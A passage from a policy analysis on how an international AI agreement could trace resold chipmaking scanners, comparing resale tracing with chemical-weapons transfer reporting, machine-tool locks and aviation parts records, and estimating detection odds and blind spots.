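The opening stock would be the least reliable figure in a real balance. For China, the best available figure is the CTS estimate, which counts arrivals rather than machines still in use. Any error in the opening stock would carry into the first balance, where it could be mistaken for diversion. Repeating the balance each year would help to tell the two apart, because a wrong opening stock leaves the same gap every year, while continuing diversion makes the gap grow.

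Each line of the balance matters more in some places than in others. Europe accounted for none of ASML's net system sales in the first half of 2026, according to Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026). In a European country, arrivals of new machines would be close to zero, and the balance would depend almost entirely on how well officials had recorded used ones.

### The June 2026 dispute as a test

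The dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China is a case in which the vendor had unusually good records. ASML wrote up its count of EUV machines after meeting US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick in April and shared it with other US officials, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). Bloomberg made the dispute public on 19 June.

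US officials claimed that a complete EUV machine might be in China and, separately, that ASML had exported equipment associated with EUV systems. They gave no documents to support either claim.

ASML's records are strong evidence against the first claim. An outside inspector would have only 340 serial numbers to check, covering 314 working machines and 26 retired ones. A working scanner on its way to China would have been out of contact with ASML for weeks.

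The records alone could not settle the claim, because a connection shows only that something with the machine's credentials is communicating. An inspector would want to visit a sample of sites and read the serial numbers. The 26 retired machines no longer send anything, so the inspector would need the proof of scrapping described earlier for those.

An inspector needs both a list of owners and a list of locations, since a tool can be sold without being delivered. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC bought an EUV tool that has stayed in the Netherlands. A list of owners would show a Chinese company with an EUV scanner, even though a list of locations would show none in China.

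The claim about associated equipment is harder to test. Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* quotes ASML as denying that it ever sent China an EUV machine, or any part or equipment "specially designed" for one. That denial doesn't cover anything a supplier, customer or parts dealer might have sent, or general-purpose gear useful for moving an EUV machine. The Dutch foreign ministry said that everything that explicitly falls under its rules needs a licence. Equipment outside those rules would have no licence file, so the Dutch government's records could not confirm or refute the US claim either.

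If the US had provided a serial number, a shipping date or a site, ASML or the Dutch government might have resolved the matter by checking one file. An agreement could require a state that alleges a hidden scanner to give the verification body at least one such detail in confidence. That would protect the state's sources to some degree and still give inspectors something to check.

### Why the same answer would be weaker for a resold DUV tool

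ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated in an interview that the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). He did not say the same about DUV machines. Independent engineers can move and install a DUV scanner, and a machine from 2008 may have no live connection to ASML, or its owner may have cut the connection.

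Suppose the allegation had concerned a 2008 XT:1700Fi. ASML could probably name the first customer and give the date of its last service visit. It could truthfully say it had no indication that the machine was in China, but this would mean little, because ASML would not expect to hear about a move there.

If ASML would notice 99 percent of moves by EUV machines, then when it has noticed nothing, the odds that a machine has moved fall to about a hundredth of what they were. If it would notice only 20 percent of moves by old DUV scanners, the odds fall by just a fifth. Both percentages are guesses, but ASML would have to notice a very high share of DUV moves before its silence was good evidence that a scanner had not moved.

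Fouquet also said that ASML had held nearly 100 percent of the Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years. If that is roughly right, ASML's delivery records are the best place to start counting scanners in China, although they leave out those resold from abroad.

### Signs of a false history

Someone who wants to hide a scanner will probably supply papers, because having none attracts attention. Each sign in the table can have an ordinary explanation, which the inspector should test first.

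| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The lens number differs from the vendor's record | Someone may have moved the nameplate to another machine | A repair that nobody reported |
| The laser's pulse count rose while the scanner was supposedly in storage | The machine was printing wafers | The seller tested it, or fitted another laser |
| Two acceptance tests, years apart, give identical figures | Someone copied the first test, since real measurements vary | A clerk attached the wrong file |
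| No storage, insurance or freight bills for a long period | Machines in storage normally cost money | The owner kept it in its own building |
| The buyer was founded shortly before the sale and closed soon after | It may be a front for another buyer | A leasing company set up to hold one machine |
| The weight on the waybill doesn't match the packing list | Some modules may have gone elsewhere | Several consignments |
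| The buyer has no clean room or suitable power supply | The machine may be going to another site | A dealer buying for stock |
| Orders for parts continue after the scanner is reported scrapped | The machine may still be running | The owner has another scanner of the same model |

Physical evidence deserves more weight than documents. A laser counter that rose by hundreds of millions of pulses is hard to reconcile with a record of the tool spending those three years in a crate, and a forger who altered the counter would also have to make it match the wear on the parts. Company details are weaker evidence, because small and short-lived firms are common among legitimate dealers.

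Inspectors should also look for histories that are too neat. The papers for a 15-year-old scanner that has changed owners twice will normally show a late delivery, a disputed invoice or a missing test. If the documents are complete and all came from the present owner, the inspector should ask the earlier owners for their own copies.

### When the vendor stops servicing a tool

A vendor may stop servicing a scanner because the owner has hired a cheaper firm, the model has become too old to support, or a government forbids it. The vendor keeps its old files but no longer updates them, so they show where the scanner was at the last visit, which may not be where it is now.

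The MATCH Act's limits on servicing could do this to many machines in China at once. If ASML stopped servicing all of the 343 scanners in the CTS estimate on the same day, its records would begin to go out of date together. Using a quarter of the earlier upper limit on resales, between one in 60 and one in 40 machines would change owners each year:

343 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 29 and 343 × 5 ÷ 40 ≈ 43

After five years, ASML's files would therefore list the wrong owner for roughly 30 to 40 scanners, several times as many as a strict agreement could allow. Some of the independent engineers who took over the work would know who the new owners are, but they would have no duty to tell anyone outside China.

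Governments could ask the vendor to make a final record of each machine on its last visit before service ends, listing the site, the owner, the serial numbers of the lens, stages and frame, and the laser's pulse count. Later inspectors could then start from that date instead of from the original delivery. The owners would have to agree to the visit, and a Chinese fab about to lose ASML's support would have little reason to do so unless Beijing was a party to the agreement.

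## How well other resold equipment has been traced

Nobody has tried to trace every used scanner, but governments and manufacturers already track other goods through several owners. The closest examples are chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, Japanese machine tools (which cut metal into precise shapes), and aircraft with their engines and parts. Most entries in the table are rough estimates.

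| | Chemicals | Japanese machine tools | Aircraft engine parts | Immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items to follow | 1,613 transfers declared for 2023 | Tens of thousands of new machines a year | Many millions of parts | 1,000 to 2,000 ASML machines, plus Nikon's |
| Price | Mostly bulk goods sold by the tonne | Under $100,000 to over $1 million | A few dollars to several hundred thousand | About $73 million for a new NXT:1980 |
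| Owners | Firms in more than 100 countries | Many thousands of factories and workshops | Airlines, leasing firms, repair shops, dealers | Perhaps a few dozen chipmakers, plus dealers and leasing firms |
| Who gains from an honest record | Governments, though a wrong figure costs them little | The maker, which needs export licences | Airlines, passengers and lenders | Vendors and lenders, but not a buyer with a hidden fab |
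| What happens when the record fails | Inspectors write to both governments | The machine may refuse to start | Regulators can ground aircraft | Possibly nothing that anyone notices |

### Chemicals: most large transfers do not match

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies trade them and requires governments to report the trade. It sorts the chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gases and other substances with almost no civilian use. Industry uses Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in much larger amounts, for example to make plastics and pesticides.

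Each year, governments report how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical they sent to and received from every other country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), compares each pair of reports. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) defines a transfer discrepancy as a case where one government reports a trade above a set threshold and the other reports nothing, or where their figures differ by more than that threshold. The threshold ranges from 1 kg for the most sensitive Schedule 2 chemical to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3.

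In the latest figures, from OPCW (2025), governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals for 2023. Of the 807 above the threshold, 567 did not match:

567 ÷ 807 ≈ 70%

For 2019, the Stimson Center reports 581 mismatches among 817 transfers, or 71 percent, so the system barely improved over the next four years. The 2023 mismatches involved 89 countries, an average of about 13 per country when each mismatch is counted for both governments.

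OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes the usual causes of transfer discrepancies, most of which are clerical. Officials type the wrong number, confuse kilograms with tonnes, or report litres where the form asks for weight. Some countries use a comma to mark thousands and others use it to mark decimals, so "1,500" can mean fifteen hundred tonnes or one and a half. Someone may also mistake one chemical for another, which can make a single shipment create two discrepancies. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January produces a mismatch in both years.

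Differences between national rules also cause mismatched reports. In one of the OPCW's examples, two governments apply the same one-tonne threshold to each company instead of to the country's total. The exporting government reports 1.2 tonnes and the importing government reports 2.6, although each followed its own law. Some exporters name a country that the cargo only passed through. Goods can also enter a free port without the government there knowing.

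The OPCW doesn't say how many of the 567 mismatches each cause explains. On its reply form, a government can report that it rechecked its figures and found no mistake, which leaves the mismatch in place. The mismatches aren't evidence that anyone diverted 567 shipments, but a real diversion could be among them and look like a typing error.

One fix was to give individual chemicals their own customs codes. The 2022 edition of the international customs nomenclature gave six-digit codes to 47 of the 49 most traded scheduled chemicals (OPCW, 2023). The mismatch rate was still 70 percent for 2023, though some countries adopt new codes late. The OPCW also runs training, including an October 2024 workshop in Madrid where 28 people from 16 countries compared ways to resolve discrepancies (OPCW, 2025).

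Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals have been traced far better. Governments declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving governments reported 28 of them. Both must notify the OPCW of a transfer, normally 30 days in advance, and the receiver may not pass the chemical on to a third country. Officials therefore deal with each shipment separately, while the people involved still remember it.

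Scanners are closer to Schedule 1 in number. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners in 2025, and the lower assumption about resales would add 25 to 38 used ones, for a total of about 160. If one in 29 of those transfers had a report from only one side, inspectors would have five or six to investigate each year:

160 × 1/29 ≈ 5.5

A missing report is much less serious than a missing scanner, and one case in 29 is a small sample. Even so, the most useful feature to copy is advance notice from both governments, with a serial number for each machine. Annual national totals would be a poor substitute. Scanners are also easier to trace than chemicals, because an inspector can visit a scanner and read its serial number years later, whereas a factory uses up chemicals or mixes them with others.

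Comparing reports from two governments exposes a transfer that only one of them declares. Even with better paperwork, this method would miss transfers that both governments conceal and sales within one country, which have no second government to report them.

A false national declaration can take years to correct. According to the OPCW, Syria amended its initial declaration 20 times, adding a weapons production site, four research sites and six chemical agents. Of the 26 problems the OPCW's specialists had raised since 2014, 19 were unresolved at the end of 2024. The treaty allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but no government did so in 2024.

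### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Some Japanese machine tools can make parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges as easily as parts for cars. Japan's economy ministry, METI, licenses exports of the more capable models, but a licence for the first sale doesn't stop the buyer from selling the machine later.

Makers therefore ask buyers to sign promises. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA), reproduces the forms. In one, the buyer agrees not to resell, transfer or re-export the machine without the supplier's written consent. Another is a certificate that goes to METI. Both apply to buyers of used machines as well as new ones.

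The promise ends when the owner sells the machine to a third party or scraps it, according to JMTBA (2024), so the next owner has to sign a new one. An owner who breaks the promise may lose service on other machines from the same supplier. In *For local subsidiaries and trading firms* (2024), JMTBA also asks dealers to find out where a used machine would go and what the new owner would do with it, and to pass the answers to the Japanese exporter.

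A signature can't stop a dishonest seller, so several makers also fit a lock. The association's notice describes machines that stop working after a move or after strong vibration. DMG MORI's *Export Control*, a page on a Japanese machine tool maker's website, explains how the company releases its own lock, which uses satellite positioning (GPS):

1. An authorised export-control employee registers the GPS position of the planned site and the name of the employee who will go there.
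2. That employee visits and takes a new GPS reading beside the machine.
3. If the two positions match, the company activates the machine. If someone has moved it without permission, it stays off.

DMG MORI says it fits these devices to all its machines to prevent military use after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy. Mazak, another Japanese maker, began fitting detectors to every new machine to prevent resale to countries and companies barred under US and Japanese export law, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.

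The locks might have prevented some earlier diversions but not others. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines suited to making submarine propellers and gave the Japanese government a false description of them. A lock would not have helped, because the maker itself was cheating. Two decades later, international inspectors in Libya found a precision measuring machine that the Japanese firm Mitutoyo had shipped to Malaysia. A lock could have interrupted that kind of onward sale.

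It is much harder to tell how well the locks work now. DMG MORI and the association give no figures for how many machines locked after an illicit sale or how many locks someone bypassed. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, journalists and Ukrainian researchers have reported Japanese machine tools in Russian arms plants, some of which arrived through intermediaries. A report is evidence that a lock failed only if the machine had one and its move should have triggered it. An older machine may have no detector, and a machine that the maker lawfully installed in Russia before the war would have had nothing to trigger its lock. Without those details, nobody can calculate a failure rate for new or secondhand machines.

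The principle suits scanners well. Most tracing methods require an inspector to find a buyer who wants to stay hidden, whereas a lock forces the buyer to contact the maker or find someone who can defeat it. Scanners are also fewer and much more expensive, so the cost of a device and a visit would be negligible.

Locking scanners would be harder in practice, however. The makers put detectors in new machines at the factory, but most of the immersion scanners that matter are already in use, and a body that wanted locks on them would need their owners' consent. Many chip plants are in Taiwan and Japan, where earthquakes are common, and a tremor that locked a scanner could stop production until the vendor cleared it. GPS may also work badly inside a large steel and concrete building. A scanner lock could instead respond when someone separates the main modules, since the machine has to come apart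 before a move.

Large chipmakers also have more bargaining power than small workshops, which have to accept their supplier's terms. A chipmaker can refuse to give a foreign vendor the ability to stop its production, and Chinese fabs have particular reason to refuse while the US Congress debates cutting off their servicing. Independent engineers who already install better stages and optics might also learn to remove a lock.

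A lock that detects movement would miss a change of owner on the same site. The association asks owners to consult the supplier before a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy, any of which could change a machine's owner without moving it.

### How aviation records owners and worn parts

Aircraft have records that used scanners lack, partly because banks and leasing firms finance so many aircraft. Under the Cape Town Convention of 2001 and its aircraft protocol, lenders and lessors can register their claims in an online International Registry, which a company in Ireland operates. The registry can also record sales, and anyone can search it. Each entry identifies the aircraft or engine by manufacturer, model and serial number.

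People keep using the registry because, in most cases, an earlier registered claim takes priority over a later or unregistered one. Suppose a bank lends money against an engine and doesn't register its claim. If the owner then borrows against the same engine from a second bank that does register, the second bank will usually be paid first if the owner goes bankrupt. Because they could lose money this way, lenders register without an inspector telling them to.

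Engines have their own entries because airlines move them between aircraft, which is a precedent for counting scanner lenses separately from frames. The registry is limited as a tracing tool because it records legal claims rather than physical locations and doesn't check whether the underlying contract is genuine. An owner with no lender can also leave a sale unregistered. Banks and leasing companies finance some scanners, and a similar registry would probably attract entries for those, but a hidden fab could pay cash and stay unregistered.

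Records are stricter for life-limited parts, such as the heavy disks that hold an engine's blades. A broken disk could destroy the engine. The manufacturer sets a maximum life for each part, usually in flight cycles, and a mechanic must remove the part at that limit even if it looks sound. US rules require the operator to record the current status of every such part and hand over the records when it sells the aircraft. Anyone who removes one must keep it from going back into service past its limit, for example by tagging it, storing it separately or damaging it beyond use.

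Buyers often demand more than the law requires. They want records covering every engine and operator the disk has had since it was new, which the trade calls back-to-birth traceability. If a year of records is missing, a buyer can't tell how much life the disk has left and may refuse it even if it is physically perfect, so the seller loses money.

This incentive applies only partly to scanners. A scanner's worth depends on what it can print, which a buyer can measure with a test wafer without knowing who owned the machine before. An agreement could create the missing incentive by requiring vendors and lenders to refuse any immersion scanner without a complete history, but this would not affect buyers who need neither vendors nor lenders.

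### The AOG Technics case

Even aviation's records failed when one dealer forged them. AOG Technics was a British company that sold engine parts to airlines, repair shops and other suppliers. From January 2019 to July 2023 it sold more than 60,000 parts, worth £6.9 million, with forged release certificates, the documents used to certify that a part is airworthy. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used airliner engine. The average price was about £115, so most were probably small parts rather than life-limited disks.

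*SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, a 2026 press release from Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecuted the case, describes how the fraud worked. The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer. He forged shipping papers to show purchases directly from manufacturers such as Safran, the French co-producer of the CFM56. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails to customers and on signed documents.

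Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* reports that thousands of used aircraft parts had papers that gave a false origin and status. A forged history can make an old part appear new, which is also a risk for scanner stages and optics.

The Serious Fraud Office says the fraud came to light when an airline asked Safran, the supposed source of one part, whether it was authentic. Safran recognised the certificate as a fake. Airline Routes & Ground Services credits an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP with exposing the fraud. British, American and European regulators then issued safety alerts covering everything AOG Technics had sold, and airlines had to ground affected aircraft. The estimated loss to airlines and manufacturers was more than £39.3 million, nearly six times what AOG Technics had charged for the parts with forged certificates. Zamora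 pleaded guilty in December 2025 and was sentenced in February 2026 to four years and eight months.

The case shows that a certificate can pass through many honest companies unchecked, but not how common such forgery is, since only discovered frauds become public. Each customer could have sent the same query to Safran in 2019, but busy repair shops had little reason to check all 60,000 cheap parts. Scanners would be much easier to check. Even at 150 resales a year, a verification body could ask the vendor to confirm the lens and frame numbers in every sale, using contact details that did not come from the seller.

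A scanner's buyer may not share the airlines' motive for checking papers. Airlines were the victims of AOG Technics, and a fake part could have killed their passengers, so an honest engineer had good reason to ask questions. A company that buys a scanner for a hidden fab may know that the papers are false and may have paid for the forgery. Its engineers will not call ASML. A scanner with a false history also doesn't put anyone in the building at risk, so no safety regulator would shut it down. The verification body would have to make the enquiry itself, before the machine reached the buyer.

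## Judging whether resale tracing is good enough for a treaty

Even if the verification body checks every sale it learns of, it will miss some scanners. A treaty can still work if the parties agree beforehand how many missing scanners they can accept, and how quickly and reliably inspectors must detect a larger loss.

### Four numbers to agree on

Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material into weapons, defines a "significant quantity" of each material, such as 8 kg of plutonium. It sets a deadline for detecting a diversion of that size, a target probability of detecting it and a limit on false alarms. According to Baker, the agency relaxes its deadlines and detection goals at declared facilities once it has concluded that a state has no undeclared facilities.

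For scanners, the first number depends on how much hidden production the parties will accept. By the earlier estimates, it is between one and five for the strict agreement and about thirty for an agreement that lets chip production keep growing.

The deadline for detecting a diverted scanner depends on how long it takes to become useful. Wasil and colleagues want warning "early" enough that the violator has not yet gained a meaningful advantage. Moving and requalifying a scanner takes months, and a wafer can then spend up to six months in the fab, so the first AI chips would probably appear eight months to a year after the sale. Inspectors who noticed the diversion within six months could still act. A yearly inventory would often be too late, because a scanner removed the day after one count would not be missed until the next. Quarterly reports would be better, and *An International Agreement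 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already calls for updating a register of AI chips every 90 days. Diverted parts leave less time, since a better wafer stage can go straight into a working machine.

For its most sensitive materials, the IAEA has traditionally aimed for a 90 percent chance of noticing a diversion. If inspectors have the same chance, p, of noticing each of n diverted scanners, and the cases are independent, then:

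chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the result to 90 percent gives the chance that inspectors need for each scanner.

| Diverted scanners that would break the agreement | Chance needed for each scanner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 37% |
| 30 | 7% |

A tracing system that detected one diversion in ten would therefore satisfy the looser agreement, because it would have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one diversion if thirty scanners were diverted. Under the strict agreement, it would have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one if five were diverted.

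### Ten diverted scanners

Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing each diverted scanner, and a state diverts ten:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

This looks comfortable, but it assumes ten unconnected sales, and a careful cheat would avoid giving inspectors ten separate chances.

| How the ten scanners move | Calculation | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unconnected sales | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ | 97% |
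| Two lots of five | 1 − 0.7² | 51% |
| One lot of ten | 0.3 | 30% |
| One dealer who forges the papers, cutting the chance to 5% for each scanner | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

The two rows for lots assume that inspectors either notice every tool in a lot or miss them all. That is a little pessimistic, because ten immersion scanners leaving one fab would attract more attention than one.

Connections between sales also help inspectors after the first discovery, because a forged certificate from one dealer gives them a reason to check all of that dealer's other sales. If ten sales are unconnected, noticing one doesn't help them find the rest. On average they would notice three of the ten, and they would have only about a 5 percent chance of noticing the six or more needed to bring the number still hidden below five. The 97 percent is the chance of starting an investigation, which would still have to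 find most of the machines.

Nobody has measured how likely a diverted scanner is to be noticed. The nearest evidence concerns AI chips. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate the effectiveness of ten ways to check compliance with US export controls. They rate tracing chips through export documents as low, because people can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures, and think it would work only against cheats of low to moderate sophistication. They rate on-site inspection as high. They give the same rating to asking users to send back randomly chosen chips at short notice, but that would be impractical for a scanner, which takes weeks to dismantle.

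Inspections can fail too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China. A replica scanner would be much harder to build than a replica server, but a real scanner with its lens removed would also look convincing from the outside. An inspector should therefore read the lens number and watch the machine expose a wafer.

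### How many false alarms inspectors could handle

ASML's 131 new immersion scanners in 2025, up to 150 resales and a few machines from Nikon make roughly 300 transfers a year. If clerks misrecord 2 percent of them, inspectors have six false alarms to clear:

300 × 0.02 = 6

A small team could investigate six mismatches, even if each one required a trip to read a lens number. If the mismatch rate were 70 percent, as it was for the chemical declarations, there would be 210, and inspectors would soon start accepting weak explanations.

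Most alarms would be false even in a well-run system. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance in any year that some state diverts five scanners, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of noticing each. The expected number of real alarms is then 0.15 a year, against six false ones:

0.1 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and 0.15 ÷ 6.15 ≈ 2.4%

About one alarm in forty would be real, so an alarm would justify asking questions but not accusing anyone. The parties should therefore limit wrong accusations rather than alarms. If inspectors failed to explain one honest mistake in a hundred, they would wrongly accuse somebody about once in 17 years. If they failed to explain one in ten, they would do so every 20 months, and governments would stop taking the accusations seriously.

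### The blind spots, from largest to smallest

The largest gap in tracing is resale inside a state that doesn't cooperate. If China stayed outside the agreement or withheld its records, tracing wouldn't cover any of the 343 scanners in the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS) estimate. At the resale rate assumed earlier, six to nine of them would change owners each year. Most of those sales would be between ordinary fabs, but outsiders couldn't identify the exceptions.

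The next group is scanners that owners resold before anyone kept a register. At the same rate, owners worldwide would resell 25 to 38 ASML immersion scanners a year. The machines were fewer and younger a decade ago, so a rough guess for the total so far is 100 to 200 resales. ASML will know about some of them. A one-time declaration would identify most of these scanners, since honest owners have little reason to hide them.

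Chinese-made immersion scanners are a smaller blind spot than the others for now, but they are growing faster. State-owned Shanghai Aishengna has begun mass production, according to an unnamed source in Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, July 2026). The news site The Information reports plans for five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, and names SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the expected customers. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and no website, and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

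No foreign resale record covers these machines, because even their first sale takes place inside China. ASML has no delivery file for them, and no foreign government has issued a licence. Foreign suppliers of components might have indirect evidence of how many machines Aishengna built, but not of who has them.

The machines may not be very good yet. Potkin's source said they need more testing and are far from matching ASML's, and analysts at JPMorgan Chase pointed out that making a handful is very different from running them reliably over thousands of wafers. But weak machines could still matter under a strict agreement. If the 20 planned for 2027 each managed a quarter of the lower estimate for an ASML scanner, and all made AI chips, they would use up the whole allowance:

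20 × 60,000 ÷ 4 = 300,000 H100-equivalents a year

Tighter control of foreign scanners could enlarge this blind spot. In Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, also from Reuters, the researcher Sanne van der Lugt says that US export controls created the business case for Chinese lithography. Chinese chipmakers may accept a weaker domestic machine over one whose servicing Washington could cut off. A treaty that made used ASML scanners hard to buy would also push these customers toward Chinese machines.

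If China joined the agreement, this gap would be the easiest to close, because there is one main manufacturer, the numbers are small, and the verification body could register each lens and frame before delivery. But the Chinese government would be vouching for a company it owns, so inspectors would need access to the factory.

Parts are probably the smallest gap in tracing by number, although nobody has counted them. The earlier guess was that 13 immersion lenses lack proof of destruction. Unrecorded stages and sensors matter mainly because they improve scanners that inspectors already know about.

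| Blind spot | Rough size | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Resale inside a state that doesn't cooperate | Up to 343 scanners in China, six to nine resales a year | That state's cooperation, or intelligence |
| Scanners already resold without records | Perhaps 100 to 200 worldwide | A one-time declaration |
| Chinese-made scanners | 25 by the end of 2027, if the plans hold | Registration at the factory |
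| Parts | Perhaps 13 lenses, unknown numbers of stages | A register of modules |

### What the proposals ask for

Proposals for AI agreements have focused on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that only two include export controls on fab equipment and only three include inspections of chip fabs. Their comparison has a category for registries of chip locations but none for registries of chipmaking machines.

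*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a typical verification proposal, describes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale computing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The plan also has to rule out hidden data centres, but none of the six layers tracks chipmaking equipment.

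| Proposal | What it asks of chipmaking equipment | What that means for a resold scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Baker (2023) | Declaration of machines that make cutting-edge AI chips, monitoring of suppliers' sales | Covered only if it is in a declared fab |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | Customs searches and fab inspections | A domestic sale would leave nothing in customs data |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) | Chain of custody for the chip supply chain, inventory audits in fabs | An audit could show that it had left, but not where it went |
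| *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) | Limits on access to critical equipment, inspection or shutdown of fabs | No rule for the scanners in a fab that closes |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | International register, transfer records, tags and audits | Closest to resale tracing, but immersion scanners are not on the sample list |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) | Authorisation and tracking of every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment | Covered if it counts as AI chipmaking equipment |
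| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Nothing specific | Not covered |

The register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would need little change to cover immersion scanners. Its first tier names EUV systems, Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers only as examples, so the scanners could be added by amendment. Enforcement would rely on compulsory declarations and tamper-resistant transfer records, and customs authorities would help catch diversions. A state or firm whose inventory did not match the records could lose access to further equipment.

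The draft treaty, *An International Agreement*, is stricter. Transfers of AI chipmaking equipment between parties would need the consensus of an Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the recipient might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Transfers to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block any sale. At about 300 transfers of immersion scanners a year, the council would have to decide about six a week, and it would probably have to delegate the routine ones.

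Two clauses in the draft treaty would create problems with used tools. The first lets parties sell each other equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips. An immersion scanner can make both kinds, so the treaty's annex would have to count it as AI chipmaking equipment wherever it is. The second ends monitoring of a chip plant once the plant has closed under satisfactory oversight. Closing plants supply used scanners, so oversight should end only when someone has recorded where each machine went.

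The draft's rules for chips would fit scanners better. Parties must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips count as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission. That rule would need softening for scanners, because ordinary fabs depend on salvaged parts.

Taiwan is a special problem because it has many immersion scanners but would probably not be a party to the treaty. The draft cites Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent, since the IAEA inspects them under an agreement that also involves the United States.

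### The case for relying on resale tracing

Immersion scanners are much easier to trace than most industrial goods because few exist and each needs a rare lens and months of expert work to get running.

AI chips are far harder to trace than scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. At the lower estimate, five diverted scanners would need more than three years to produce chips with that much computing power. So when a treaty began, there would be more uncertainty about existing chips than about scanners, and scanner tracing could be useful without being perfect. Scanner tracing would matter more each year, as inspectors found the old chips and any hidden production accumulated.

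The evidence supports the point about numbers better than the point about expert installation. Independent engineers have reportedly fitted better stages and optics to scanners in China without ASML's help, so a buyer can avoid the vendor. Those engineers are still potential witnesses, as are the movers and freight agents. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their success depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A state that moved a scanner with its own staff would have fewer people who might report it.

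Records can also expose a false explanation. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. An inspector with a scanner's freight papers could likewise show that its owner's explanation was false, if something had already drawn attention to the site.

### The case against relying on it

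A government that wants to hide a scanner controls its own customs service, courts and companies, so it can supply matching false papers from all of them. It can also keep everyone away from a building that no record mentions, however good the records are elsewhere.

Nuclear history supports this argument. For decades the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Baker examined the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the sites in any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began looking mainly or only because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

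But the same history weakens the conclusion that inspection can't work. After Iraq, governments gave the IAEA wider rights to visit undeclared sites, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. If the treaty allowed such visits, a missing scanner could justify one, just as an intelligence tip does.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to notify a UN commission and get approval before importing a wide range of nuclear-related equipment. Any purchase without that approval was a violation, so inspectors didn't have to prove what the equipment was for. A treaty could treat any unregistered immersion scanner as a violation in the same way. Inspectors would have to find the machine but not prove that it had printed AI chips, and its owner couldn't excuse it by producing an order for car chips.

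The argument against tracing remains strong for resales in a state that refuses to cooperate, and for scanners that such a state builds itself. In both cases, the treaty would depend on intelligence agencies.

### Three possible scopes

The cheapest register would cover only new sales. Vendors would report the lens number and site of each new immersion scanner, and the buyer would agree to report any later move. Vendors already hold most of this information, so fabs would pay almost nothing. But at 2025 sales rates, fewer than a third of the world's immersion scanners would be on the register after five years, and anyone trying to cheat would buy an older, unregistered one.

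A limited start can still be worthwhile, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly when they want to.

A second scope would also cover licensed dealers, including brokers, leasing firms and auction houses. To keep its licence, a dealer would have to confirm the lens and frame numbers with the vendor, give 14 days' notice of each sale and accept audits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest accredited private auditors for chip exports because the US export-control agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The same approach could work here.

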